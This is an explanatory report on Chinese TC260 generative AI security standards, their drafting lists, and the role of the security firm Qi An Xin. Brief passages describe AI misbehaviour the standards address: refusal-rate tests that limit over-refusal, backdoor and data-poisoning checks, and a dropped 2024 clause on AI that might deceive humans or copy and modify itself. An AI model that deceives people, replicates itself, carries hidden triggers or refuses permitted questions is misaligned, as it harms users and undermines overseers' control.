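# Qi An Xin and the drafting of China's TC260 AI security standards

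## TC260, Qi An Xin and what a drafting unit is

TC260 is China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Since 2024 it has produced the documents that detail what generative AI providers must do about security in China. Chinese standards usually open with a foreword that lists the "drafting units" (起草单位), the organisations that took part in the drafting. These lists are one of the few public clues to who contributed to the rules.

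Qi An Xin (奇安信) is a large Chinese cybersecurity company that sells AI security products, but it is not listed as a drafting unit in TC260's most important AI security documents. These are the central generative AI security document, issued in 2024, and three national standards that followed in 2025. Several of Qi An Xin's competitors are listed in the forewords. How much its absence means depends on what a drafting unit is and how many other ways a company can take part in a standard.

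### The company

Qi An Xin was founded in 2014, trades on the Shanghai stock exchange and sells mainly to government bodies and companies. In its annual report for 2025, it reported revenue of 4.39 billion yuan, up 1% on the year before, and a loss of 1.29 billion yuan. Security products brought in 2.71 billion yuan, security services 0.85 billion, and hardware and other sales 0.83 billion. An investment arm of China Electronics, a state-owned group, holds 23% of the shares, and the company's chairman, Qi Xiangdong, holds 22%. AI security standards are close to Qi An Xin's business because it sells products that use AI for security work and products that protect AI itself. QAX-GPT, launched in August 2023, sorts security alerts, at 16 a minute according to a preliminary estimate in the company's sustainability report for 2023. GPT-Guard, launched at the same time, controls what staff enter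 into large models so that company data does not leak. Securities Times (证券时报) has reported that a very large technology group is using SafeSkill, a newer AI security product. According to the annual report, the market researcher IDC also listed Qi An Xin as a recommended vendor in a 2025 review of large-model security assessment services.

### The committee

TC260, whose full designation is SAC/TC260, formally answers to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's 2022 Measures for National Standards (*国家标准管理办法*), the national standardization authority sets up each technical committee and entrusts it with drafting recommended standards, collecting comments on them and reviewing them.

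The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, also has strong influence over the committee's AI work. SESEC, a European-funded office that follows Chinese standard-setting, attended the committee's first "Standards Week" of 2026 in Zhuhai. The agenda it published lists Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, among the opening speakers (SESEC, 2026). SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes a mandatory standard on AI agents that the CAC proposed. A third body, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), serves as the committee's secretariat. CESI sits under the industry ministry and, despite its name, is not part of the China Electronics group that owns shares in Qi An Xin.

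TC260 used to be called the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, and older forewords carry that name. It is now the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee, a name SESEC was already using in connection with a document that TC260 released on 4 March 2024.

Working groups do most of the technical work. Those that met in Zhuhai covered cryptography, authentication, security assessment, communications, network security management, data security and emerging technologies. A new study group on international standards and a new Working Group 9 (WG9) on AI security also met there. TC260 had only opened its public call for WG9 members on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership of Artificial Intelligence*. By April the group had 89 member organisations,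 and its chair was Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

SESEC names only five of WG9's 89 members, all foreign-invested companies such as Microsoft (China) and Siemens (China). Qi An Xin's membership is unconfirmed, as is any seat for the company or its staff on the committee itself. Membership in WG9 matters less for the four generative AI documents, because the group was formed after all of them.

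### The kinds of document

TC260's name appears on texts of very different weight.

A GB standard is mandatory. The Measures for Mandatory National Standards, *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), reserve mandatory standards for protecting health, life and property, national security and the environment, and for meeting the basic needs of economic and social management. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails such a standard. GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, has been in force since 1 September 2025. In 2026 the Standardization Administration ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, and the first on the list sets basic security requirements for AI agents. China Mobile leads the drafting of that standard, according to SESEC.

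A GB/T standard is a recommended national standard. The state encourages its use, for instance in public procurement, but generally does not require it. For generative AI, the standard is somewhat more binding than "recommended" suggests, because providers must carry out a security assessment when they file their algorithms with the authorities, and the assessment must follow TC260's Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (SESEC, 2024). That text began as the 2024 document and became one of the 2025 standards.

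That 2024 version, TC260-003, was a TC260 technical document, meaning the committee issued it itself, outside the procedure for national standards. It is easy to confuse with a GB/Z, a "guiding technical document" that does go through that procedure and covers technology that is still developing.

Practice guides, numbered TC260-PG, are non-binding advice from the committee. They can be a first step towards a national standard. In March 2026 the secretariat released a draft practice guide on consumer camera security, and within weeks a working group was discussing a national standard that builds on it.

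Group standards come from associations and industry alliances, not state bodies. When Tian Shihong (2017), then head of the Standardization Administration, presented the revision of the Standardization Law to the national legislature, he complained that the old law restricted associations and companies too tightly and resulted in too few useful standards. Group standards that work well in practice can now become national standards. A company's credit in a group standard on AI is real, but it isn't a TC260 credit.

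### How a GB/T standard comes about

*Analysis of the National Standards Management System and Mechanism* (Che, Du and Pang, 2024) describes the 2022 Measures as fully rewriting the 1990 rules and dropping many practices of the planned economy. Most of the steps below come from those Measures, but the open call and the pilot trials come from TC260's practice as SESEC reports it.

1. **Proposal.** Any government body, association, company or citizen may suggest a standard, and for a GB/T they can take the idea straight to the technical committee. The formal application has to include a draft of the standard, so somebody has written a first text before the project officially exists.

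2. **Project approval.** An expert body assesses the application. The Standardization Administration then invites public comment on the proposed project, normally for at least 30 days, and if it agrees it issues a plan. Drafting units become public here. The fifth batch of GB/T plans that the Standardization Administration (2025) issued covers 256 projects, with one column for the managing body and another for the drafting units. The first entry, a fire test for flame-retardant paper, has the national fire protection committee in the first column and seven institutes and companies in the second.

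3. **Open call for drafting organisations.** SESEC describes this call as mandatory for standardization projects. The Measures themselves ask only for a drafting group with expertise and broad representation, and the call looks like TC260's way of finding one. Its timing can vary. For the GB/T version of the Basic Requirements, TC260 called for drafters on the day it released the technical document.

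4. **Drafting.** The group writes a draft for comment together with the drafting notes (编制说明). The notes have to cover where the task came from, how the drafting went, the grounds for the main provisions, any tests, and how the group settled major disagreements.

5. **Public comment.** The draft and the notes go online, normally for at least 60 days. The committee also has to ask affected ministries, companies, consumer organisations and research institutes directly. It then works through the replies and prepares a version for review.

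6. **Pilot trials.** The Measures provide for testing a standard's requirements where necessary, without prescribing pilots. For the three generative AI standards, TC260's secretariat held a session on 28 April 2024 to encourage companies to join trials. In the case of the Basic Requirements, companies were to assess themselves against the draft while a technical support group trained them and answered questions. The trials overlapped with the public comment period.

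7. **Review and approval.** The committee examines the text at a meeting. A ministry or industry association checks the result, and the Standardization Administration approves, numbers and publishes it. From plan to submission a GB/T may take 18 months, with an extension of up to six.

A TC260 technical document avoids much of this. It needs no project plan or approval from the Standardization Administration, and SESEC reports that it needs no open call for drafting organisations. SESEC says TC260 chose this form for TC260-003 because companies urgently needed to know how to comply with the government's Interim Measures on generative AI. Before the release, TC260 held several closed-door sessions at which the main drafters explained the text and took questions from Chinese and foreign companies. Nobody collected formal comments at these sessions, and companies that wanted to object had to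 send an email.

Qi An Xin's four missing credits are not equally significant. There was no open call for the 2024 document, but there was one for the GB/T version of the same text. Qi An Xin either did not apply or applied and was not listed, and the public record does not show which.

### What "drafting unit" means

A drafting unit is an organisation that a standard's foreword lists as having taken part in drafting it. The 2022 Measures regulate the "drafting group" (起草工作组) and its tasks, but they do not define a drafting unit or set a minimum contribution for becoming one. A listing therefore shows that an organisation was credited, but not how much its staff contributed.

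The managing body (归口单位) is responsible for the standard, and for the documents here it is TC260. It is listed separately from the drafting unit from the first piece of paperwork onwards. That is the project proposal form for recommended standards (*推荐性国家标准项目建议书*), which has a box for each. The label "a TC260 standard" therefore identifies the body responsible for the text, but not the companies that worked on it.

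Individual drafters (起草人) are a separate category from drafting units. The nomination form that Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics published for a 2024 Jiangsu provincial science prize had one column for patent owners and drafting units and another for inventors and individual drafters. Drafting a standard evidently counts as an achievement in China, roughly as a patent does.

The remaining roles are harder to see from outside.

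| Role | What the person or organisation does | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting unit | Takes part in drafting, as an organisation | Project plan and foreword |
| Drafter | Takes part in drafting, as an individual | Foreword |
| Managing body | Carries responsibility for the standard | Project plan and foreword |
| Committee or working group member | Discusses projects and drafts; the committee also reviews the final text | Patchy: SESEC names 5 of WG9's 89 members |
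| Pilot participant | Tries out the draft on its own service | No required listing; may turn up in the drafting notes |
| Commenter | Sends in objections or proposed wording | A table of comments goes to the approving authority; the Measures do not require its publication |

The last three rows cover ways a company could have influenced a standard without any foreword showing it. For example, a security company that tested a draft on a client's model and sent in ten pages of corrections may have changed the text more than the last name on the drafting list. Nothing in the public record shows that Qi An Xin did this for the generative AI standards, but the forewords cannot rule it out.

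A drafting list does not show whether a company named on it also had a vote on the standard. In fields without a technical committee, the Measures call for a review panel of at least 15 experts and bar drafters from sitting on it, but TC260 is a technical committee, and its meetings and votes follow a separate regulation.

### Qihoo 360 is not Qi An Xin

The company listed as 北京奇虎科技有限公司 is Beijing Qihoo Technology, better known as Qihoo 360, a competitor of Qi An Xin. A reader could easily mistake it for Qi An Xin and miscount the credit, because both are Beijing security companies whose distinctive names start with 奇 (*qi*).

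Qihoo 360 and Qi An Xin are confused partly because Qi Xiangdong has led both. The World Economic Forum's old profile, *Qi Xiangdong*, lists him as president of Qihoo 360, which he founded in 2005 after two years as a vice-president of Yahoo China. He is now chairman of Qi An Xin and its second-largest shareholder. Older articles that tie him to "360" were correct when written, but they don't justify reading a present-day credit for 奇虎 (Qihoo) as one for 奇安信 (Qi An Xin).

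A reader can also miss Qi An Xin where it does appear, because the group uses more than one legal name. The listed parent is 奇安信科技集团股份有限公司, the name on Qi An Xin's draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*. A second company, 奇安信网神信息技术（北京）股份有限公司, is often shortened to 奇安信网神, and the annual report credits many of the group's awards to it. A third, 奇安盘古（上海）信息技术有限公司, does not contain the full brand name. The prize nomination from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics lists all three as joint owners of a single patent. Searching a foreword for 奇安信 misses the third company, while searching for 奇安 finds all three and does not match 奇虎.

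## The generative AI security standards and who drafted them

Qi An Xin does not appear in the forewords of any of the four documents under any of its three legal names. The oldest, TC260-003, is a February 2024 technical document on generative AI services. The other three are recommended national standards that the Chinese authorities issued on 25 April 2025 and that took effect on 1 November that year. GB/T 45654 is the national-standard version of TC260-003. GB/T 45652 covers the data used to train models, and GB/T 45674 covers data annotation, which means labelling examples and writing sample answers for training.

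| Document | Subject | Drafting units | First three names | Qi An Xin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260-003 (2024) | Generative AI services | 35 | CESI, CNCERT/CC, Zhongguancun Laboratory | No |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Generative AI services | 41 | CESI, CNCERT/CC, Zhejiang University | No |
| GB/T 45652-2025 | Training data | 28 | Zhongguancun Laboratory, CNCERT/CC, CESI | No |
| GB/T 45674-2025 | Data annotation | 41 | CNCERT/CC, CESI, Zhongguancun Laboratory | No |

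The first institution listed in each standard is CESI, the national computer emergency response centre CNCERT/CC, or Zhongguancun Laboratory, a Beijing research laboratory. Xu Ke is the first individual drafter listed for the training data standard and Zhang Zhen for the annotation standard. Both had already been among the first five drafters of TC260-003. The forewords name the individual drafters but not their employers.

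The four lists have 145 entries in total, covering about 70 different organisations. Only twelve organisations appear on all four: the three leading institutions, Tsinghua University, the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, China Mobile, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, iFlytek and Topsec. Topsec is the only specialist security company among them.

### The security companies

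The next table gives each company's place in each list.

| Company | TC260-003 | GB/T 45654 | GB/T 45652 | GB/T 45674 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topsec | 24th | 37th | 5th | 6th |
| Qihoo 360 | – | 18th | 21st | 24th |
| Tianyi Security (China Telecom) | – | 41st | 11th | 34th |
| Venustech | – | – | 27th | 27th |
| Sangfor | – | 27th | – | – |
| Qi An Xin | – | – | – | – |

Qi An Xin's absence in 2024 was unremarkable, since four of these five competitors were also absent. By 2025 all five had at least one credit. Venustech's two credits are under different legal names. Its Beijing security subsidiary is listed in the training data standard and the parent group in the annotation standard, so a search for one exact name would find only one of them.

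Like Qi An Xin, NSFOCUS and DBAPPSecurity, two other large, publicly traded Chinese security vendors, are in none of the four lists. Qihoo 360 develops its own language models, so it may have been included as much for those as for its security products. The forewords don't give reasons for including or omitting companies.

### How the group grew

Work on the national standard began in June 2023, before TC260-003 came out, according to Geopolitechs (2024) in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*. In August and September 2023, the drafting group reported to a TC260 working group and to a meeting of experts reviewing standards projects. On 11 May 2024, a second working group agreed to publish the draft, and the public could comment until 22 July.

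TC260's open call for drafting organisations, in March 2024, therefore came about nine months into the work. Companies that answered it joined when the text was already well advanced, but the list of drafting units was still open. Of the 41 drafting units of GB/T 45654, 24 had also worked on TC260-003. Another, the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, appears to be the Shanghai AI Laboratory from the 2024 list under a second name. The other 16 were new, including Qihoo 360, Sangfor and Tianyi Security. The foreword doesn't show whether they joined through the call or by invitation.

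The AI developers changed as well. 01.AI, the video platform Kuaishou and the AI security company RealAI joined, and are credited in all three 2025 standards. ModelBest also joined, as did DeepSeek, which is credited only in GB/T 45654. Baichuan and Zhipu, both on the 2024 list, are credited in none of the 2025 standards. SenseTime is no longer on the services list but is credited in the annotation standard.

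### What GB/T 45654 requires

The standard applies to anyone who offers the public a service that generates text, images, audio or video. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) in its title can mean "safety" or "security". Most of the standard concerns what models produce and what developers train them on, and much less concerns attacks on computer systems. For this reason, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both the 2024 and 2025 versions, chose "safety" in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

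The core of GB/T 45654 is a catalogue of 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", from inciting subversion of the state to spreading false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five kinds of commercial wrongdoing, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven kinds of harm to other people's rights, such as their privacy or reputation
- two failings, inaccuracy and unreliability, that count where a service has high security needs, as in medicine or critical infrastructure

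Providers must check training data against the first four groups, which contain 29 risks. Before collecting from a source, which can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset, they must examine a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, they must not collect from that source. After collection they must sample again, and they must not train on data from a source that exceeds the limit.

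At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. Under the test described in an annex, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every risk and updates it monthly. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions for human checking and at least 1,000 for checking by keywords or a classifier, and the model must reach 90% in both checks.

A model could score well on that test by refusing anything sensitive, so a second test measures refusals. The provider needs one bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must not refuse. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups, and heroes and martyrs. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model should refuse at least 95% of those from the first bank and at most 5% of those from the second.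 Providers also need a bank of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, to help filter data and check outputs.

Some of the requirements are closer to a security company's usual work. Providers must monitor inputs for injection attacks and data theft, audit their development frameworks and code, and regularly test models for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). They must also keep the systems that train a model separate from those that run it. The standard is meant for third-party assessors as well as providers, so a company such as Qi An Xin can sell assessments based on it without having helped to write it.

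### What changed from TC260-003

The numerical thresholds are the same in both versions, but the refusal rates are no longer requirements. TC260-003 set the 95% and 5% refusal rates in its main text, while GB/T 45654 puts them in an informative annex as a reference method. On refusals, the main text now requires only that models refuse plainly extreme or provocative questions and answer all others. The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% threshold for outputs remain in the main text.

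Several requirements were dropped. The 2024 document allowed providers to build on another company's foundation model only if that model was registered with the authorities. Geopolitechs noticed that the May 2024 draft omitted this rule, which had drawn considerable criticism from China's AI industry, and concluded that providers were now free to build on open models such as Meta's Llama 3. The final standard also omits the rule, but this doesn't show that regulators will accept any foreign model.

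The final standard of 2025 also omits a supply-chain check that was in TC260-003. That document required providers to assess whether their supply of chips, software and computing power was secure, with an emphasis on continuity. CSET singled out the clause as a notable addition to the preliminary draft of October 2023.

GB/T 45654 has no equivalent of TC260-003's paragraph on long-term dangers, and for readers interested in catastrophic risk this is the biggest loss. TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay particular attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons.

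The 2024 text required providers to suspend users who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 text lets providers set and publish their own limits. The 2025 text also adds the backdoor tests and a section on models that run on a user's own device. Two device makers, Lenovo and OPPO, joined the drafting list in the same period, which is consistent with the new section on such models, though the foreword doesn't show who wrote which clause.

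### How the standard supports registration

TC260-003 tied the security assessment to registration (备案), the filing that providers make with the authorities. A provider had to assess itself, or hire an assessor, against every clause and mark each one as met, not met or not applicable, with evidence or an explanation. If the provider did the assessment itself, at least three people had to sign the report: the company's legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of its legal part. The provider submitted the report when registering. Failing a clause did not automatically mean failing the whole assessment, because the document allowed an overall finding of partial compliance.

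GB/T 45654 no longer contains these instructions on reporting and signatures. Its annex instead gives assessors a method, an expected result and a pass-or-fail rule for each item. According to its introduction, the standard supports registration, testing and assessment, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how fast they release new models. This doubt is reasonable for requirements that need continuous effort, such as weekly keyword updates, but it applies less to the initial assessment, which a provider must complete before registering.

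### The two data standards

The other two standards of 2025 cover parts of the same system in more detail. GB/T 45652 repeats the 5% limit on illegal or harmful content and adds rules on data sources. Each type of data, such as images or text in one language, needs at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of it. Providers must record the web address or supplier of data they collect from outside. The standard also recommends checking for poisoned data, which an attacker plants to make a model worse in general or to cause errors on particular inputs.

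GB/T 45674 divides annotation staff into labellers, reviewers, supervisors and people who settle disagreements, and nobody may review a task they labelled. It recommends that safety examples, which teach a model to respond safely, make up at least 3% of all annotations, with at least 200 for each risk. If more than 5% of the safety examples in a batch fail the check, the batch is void.

### The labelling standard with no drafting list

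GB 45438-2025, the mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, supports labelling rules that the CAC and three other government bodies published in March 2025. It sets out two kinds of label. The visible or audible kind tells people that AI made the content. On an image, the label's text must be at least 5% as high as the shortest side, and on a video it must stay up for at least two seconds. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The hidden kind is stored in the file's metadata and records the provider and a unique number for the content.

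The foreword names no drafting units or individual drafters. The only organisation it names is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party name of the CAC, which is listed as proposer and managing body. It does not mention TC260, although *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports that the committee finalised the standard with the State Administration for Market Regulation.

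The foreword of GB 45438 names no drafters because Article 19 of the 2020 Measures for Mandatory National Standards forbids it to identify the drafting units or individual drafters. It must identify only the government department that organised the drafting. Qi An Xin's absence from the foreword is therefore not evidence that the company had no part in the drafting, and GB 45438 cannot be counted as a fifth document without the company.

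Two other public sources would list Qi An Xin if it helped draft the standard. Article 21 of the same Measures requires the drafting notes to name the drafters and their employers, and Article 40 lets anyone look up the drafting units and drafters on the national standards information platform once the standard is out.

### Newer work

TC260 has continued to build on the labelling standard. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opened consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods* (2025) describes a June 2025 draft practice guide on putting hidden labels into text files such as PDFs. The comment period lasted less than two weeks.

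The Standardization Administration's June 2026 plan lists the mandatory standard on AI agents as a new standard rather than a revision, and gives TC260 18 months to finish it. The plan names China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT/CC as the drafting units. They do not include Qi An Xin or any other specialist security company. More organisations may join before the standard is finished, but its foreword won't be allowed to name any of the drafters.

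## Where Qi An Xin is named in AI and security standards

No TC260 AI document found so far names Qi An Xin in its foreword. However, the World Internet Conference's *Global AI Standards Development Report* (2025) describes the company as taking part in six TC260 texts, five of them about AI. If that is right, Qi An Xin contributed to TC260's AI work even though it was missing from the central generative AI documents.

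Besides that report, the main sources are a 2018 standard on another subject, the drafting notes for a group standard on software testing, and the company's statements about itself. The table lists the evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of evidence | Document | Qi An Xin's part |
|---|---|---|
| Foreword of a TC260 AI document | None found | – |
| Drafting list of another TC260 standard | GB/T 37024-2018, on internet-of-things gateways | First two of nine drafting units |
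| Another body's document | Drafting notes for the group standard | Direction, schedule, quality and reviews |
| Another body's document | World Internet Conference report | Four staff among the contributors; a case study on the company's standards work |
| Company's own claim | Standard on "zero trust" architecture | Led the drafting |
| Company's own claim | 10 national and 5 industry standards | Took part |

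### A TC260 credit outside AI

GB/T 37024-2018 sets security requirements for internet of things gateways, which connect sensors to a wider network. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics reproduced the standard's drafting list in the 2024 prize nomination. The first drafting unit is Legendsec (网神信息技术), evidently an earlier name of 奇安信网神. Beijing Qi An Xin Technology (北京奇安信科技有限公司) is second, and CESI is fifth.

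Qi Xiangdong and Wu Yunkun, who is now Qi An Xin's president, are the first two of the 20 individual drafters listed. Two senior executives are unlikely to have written most of a technical text on gateways, so the order probably reflects rank more than contribution. The list comes second-hand from a prize nomination, and Qi An Xin was one of the four nominated organisations. But the nomination gives the standard's number, so a false list would be easy to expose.

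A search for 奇安 misses Legendsec under its old name, so in older standards it is worth searching for 网神 as well.

### The World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference is an international organisation that holds a summit in Wuzhen, in eastern China. Its November 2025 report surveys AI standards around the world and ends with an appendix of case studies. Most of the writing team came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute.

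Qi An Xin appears in the report twice. The list of experts and contributors includes four of its employees: Wang Zhanyi (王占一), An Jincheng (安锦程), Kong Jian (孔坚) and Jiang Weisheng (姜伟生). No organisation has more people on that list, and Qihoo 360 and Sangfor have one each. The four are credited for a report about standards, which is not itself a standard.

The second appearance is a case study, which matters more here. According to the World Internet Conference, Qi An Xin took part in work on:

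- two published national standards, one a security framework for AI computing platforms and the other a set of general security requirements for internet information services
- a planned national standard for assessing how mature an organisation's AI security capabilities are
- a planned national standard for classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- a planned national standard on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for generating or altering media with AI
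- a TC260 practice guide on responding to security emergencies in generative AI services
- a telecommunications industry standard on large models for security work, which is not a TC260 text

The case study uses the word 参与 ("took part") throughout, which could mean that Qi An Xin was one of the drafting units or that it had a smaller role. These remain the case study's claims until the standards' forewords confirm them.

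The claims may also come from Qi An Xin itself. Every company with a case study in the appendix has staff among the report's contributors, so the companies probably supplied much of the text. Qi An Xin's annual report for 2025 then lists the case study among the company's mentions in third-party reports, although the account probably came from the company.

The claims are still worth taking seriously. They give exact titles, which would be risky to invent, and two of the planned standards, on maturity and on classification, match projects that the main part of the report attributes to TC260. The case study also makes no claim to any of the four generative AI documents, which fits their forewords, but this is weak evidence because the case studies are incomplete. The one on Qihoo 360 mentions three national standards on large models but none of the three generative AI standards that credit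 the company.

Qi An Xin may have joined some projects and not others partly because of their subjects. Protecting computing platforms and responding to incidents are ordinary work for a security company, whereas GB/T 45654 deals mostly with what a model may and may not produce. But subject can't be the whole explanation, because Topsec is also a specialist security company and is credited in all four generative AI documents.

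### TC260's other AI documents

The four generative AI documents are a small part of TC260's work on AI. By late January 2025, according to SESEC (2025), the committee had published 12 recommended national standards, one technical document and three practice guides on AI security, and was developing eight more texts. It had just asked for comments on a plan for organising all of these. The plan follows the risk categories in the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, which has three kinds of risk within AI systems (models and algorithms, data, and systems) and four from their use (network, physical, cognitive and ethical).

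TC260 released the first version of that framework in September 2024 and the second a year later. By November 2025 it had also issued a technical document on large models in government and was working on a national standard on AI applications involving minors. Qi An Xin has not been confirmed as a contributor to either version of the framework or to TC260's standard on assessing machine-learning algorithms.

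TC260's special working group on big data security initiated the committee's first white paper on AI security standards, dated October 2019. It reviews threats to AI, existing standards and the need for new ones. According to the summary by CSET (2019), the appendices list China's AI security standards of the time and give examples of security work by Chinese technology companies and IBM. Whether Qi An Xin contributed is unconfirmed. The same working group published a new edition, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), whose list of contributing organisations begins with CESI and four universities. The first eleven names include SenseTime, Tencent Cloud, Huawei and Alibaba but not Qi An Xin, which could appear further down. A credit in a white paper would count for less than one in a standard, since a white paper sets no requirements.

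A more recent list appears in the general provisions volume of TC260's draft practice guide on AI application security, which the secretariat released for comment in January 2026. The foreword names 22 drafting units, starting with CESI. The next seven are public bodies for broadcasting, transport, health, education and emergency management, and two state-owned banks. Most of these match the industries for which TC260 was already preparing AI security guides, so the committee seems to have recruited organisations that use AI or oversee its use. The technology companies come last, from ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine to Ant Group.

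Qi An Xin is not among the 22, and none of its four contributors to the World Internet Conference report is among the 51 individual drafters. Two other names appear both in the report and among the drafters: Peng Juntao (彭骏涛) and Liu Jiaqi (柳嘉琪), whom the report lists under Alibaba and Huawei. Some contributors to the report therefore probably also draft for TC260, but there is no sign here that Qi An Xin's staff do.

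The draft doesn't settle whether Qi An Xin took part in writing it. Its list of drafting units ends with 等 ("and others"), so a company could have contributed without being named. The 22 names also include no commercial security specialists, so Qi An Xin's competitors are missing too.

### What Qi An Xin did in one drafting group

The clearest description of Qi An Xin's work in a drafting group comes from a group standard outside AI, a guide to testing software on a cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated network where people can practise attacks without endangering real systems. The tests are meant to show whether software is 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), which in practice means that its users are less exposed to hidden backdoors or to a supplier cutting them off.

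The drafting notes, published with the draft for comment, divide the work as follows:

- Qi An Xin set the standard's direction and positioning, managed the schedule and quality, and organised reviews and improvements.
- Ruanji Network Technology (软极网络技术) designed the structure, wrote the main content and dealt with the other participants.
- An alliance for protecting critical infrastructure brought in experts to review each stage.
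- Peking University, Changsha's metro operator and several others wrote or expanded sections from their own experience.

The notes list Qi An Xin first, but another company wrote most of the text. Qi An Xin acted more like a project manager than an author. That role may have been more influential, since whoever sets a standard's direction largely decides its purpose.

The company also had a commercial interest in the subject. Anyone applying the standard needs a cyber range, and Qi An Xin's plans for its new research centre in Hong Kong include building such ranges, according to its sustainability report for 2023. According to the notes, the group had no major disagreements and based its method on tests of government and research systems, whose details it could not publish.

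### What the company says about its standards work

In the same sustainability report, Qi An Xin says it took part in 10 published national cybersecurity standards and 5 industry standards. It describes only one at length, a reference architecture for zero trust. In this approach, a system checks every user and device, even those already inside the network. Qi An Xin says it led the drafting, a much bigger role than taking part, and that the text had reached the final approval stage in 2023. It calls this China's first basic, general standard on zero trust. This standard also covers general cybersecurity, not AI.

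The annual report for 2025 adds two certificates for AI products, both from institutions under the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry's Third Research Institute certified GPT-Guard as a guardrail for large models, at its "enhanced" level. The ministry's assessment centre for cybersecurity protection gave QAX-GPT a "leading" rating for large-model security. The Third Research Institute is also a drafting unit for all four generative AI documents, so Qi An Xin deals with at least one of the institutions that write the rules, but as a company whose product the institute tests. The certificates are not evidence of who wrote the criteria.

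### Qi Xiangdong's case for common standards

In a speech at the Beijing Cyber Security Conference in June 2024, Qi An Xin's chairman argued for AI security standards of a very different kind from TC260's generative AI documents. The company's magazine printed the speech in full.

Qi argues that security products raise far more alerts than people can check. Qi An Xin surveyed organisations with more than 10,000 employees and found that 86% had fewer than ten people working on security operations, who examined less than 5% of the alerts. The company also reviewed 2,959 incidents that its staff had handled. Qi said that in every successful attack, the victim's security products had raised an alert that nobody followed up. He expects AI to close this gap if the data is good, organisations plan their security systems as a whole, and standards are unified.

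Qi uses "unified standards" to mean a common data format and a common set of commands. Security products would use the format to pass data to an AI system. Many organisations have bought products from several vendors that cannot read each other's data, so the AI receives a jumble of formats. The commands would be precise enough to trigger a single function on a single device. Without such commands, an AI system might recognise an attack but be unable to make another vendor's firewall block it. Qi gave the example of a financial company that linked AI to its firewalls and other security products and cut the time needed to contain a threat from ten minutes to seconds.

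The technical argument is reasonable, and a competitor could make it too, but it also suits Qi An Xin commercially. In the same speech, Qi said that only companies with the most staff, critical infrastructure protection work and incident experience could gather good enough data, and he presented his own company as the market leader. The magazine's editor, Li Jianping, concluded in the same issue that customers should work with large security companies. Common formats could also help small vendors by making their products easier for customers to combine with a market leader's, though much would depend on whose formats became the standard.

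TC260 is working on the related problem of connecting cybersecurity products to each other. This was the topic of one of the six technical exchanges at its Standards Week in spring 2026, and another covered AI security standards and their applications, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). Standards on connecting products would be closer to what Qi asked for than anything in the generative AI documents, so their drafting lists are a more natural place to look for Qi An Xin.

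## What drafting credits show about standard-setting in China

Of four conclusions that might be drawn from the drafting lists, the best supported is that the state leads while companies supply expertise. There is less support for the conclusions that the companies named in the lists shaped the text and that security vendors write rules to sell their own products. The least supported, at least for Qi An Xin, is that TC260 shut out the companies left off them.

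### Did the listed companies shape the text?

The argument is that an organisation appears in a foreword because it took part in drafting, and that whoever takes part in drafting influences the wording. Topsec, with four credits, would therefore have helped shape China's generative AI rules.

GB/T 45654 lists 41 drafting units and 84 individual drafters for about five pages of requirements, so a small core probably did most of the writing. Yao Xiangzhen, Hao Chunliang and Zhang Yanting are the first three drafters listed in both the standard and TC260's draft practice guide of January 2026, and CESI is the first drafting unit in both. Eleven more names appear in both documents.

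The order of the list might separate the main authors from the rest. Many local governments treat it that way when they subsidise standards work, paying more for a higher place in the foreword. SESEC's *Translation of the National and Association Standard Subsidies for Various Provinces* (2025) collects subsidy policies, some now expired, from 21 provinces and cities. The table shows what two of these policies, from Yunnan and a development zone in Shanxi, offer for a new national standard. It also includes the 2024 rules of Jiading district in Shanghai, a draft 2025 funding guide from Haidian district in Beijing and a 2021 draft from Chaozhou, a city in Guangdong. The amounts are upper limits, except in Shanxi and Jiading.

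| Place | First or lead unit (yuan) | Second | Third | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yunnan | 300,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Shanxi zone | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Jiading | 150,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 for fourth, 10,000 for fifth |
| Chaozhou (draft) | 150,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Haidian (draft) | 500,000 in total for the first three | Shared | Shared | Nothing |

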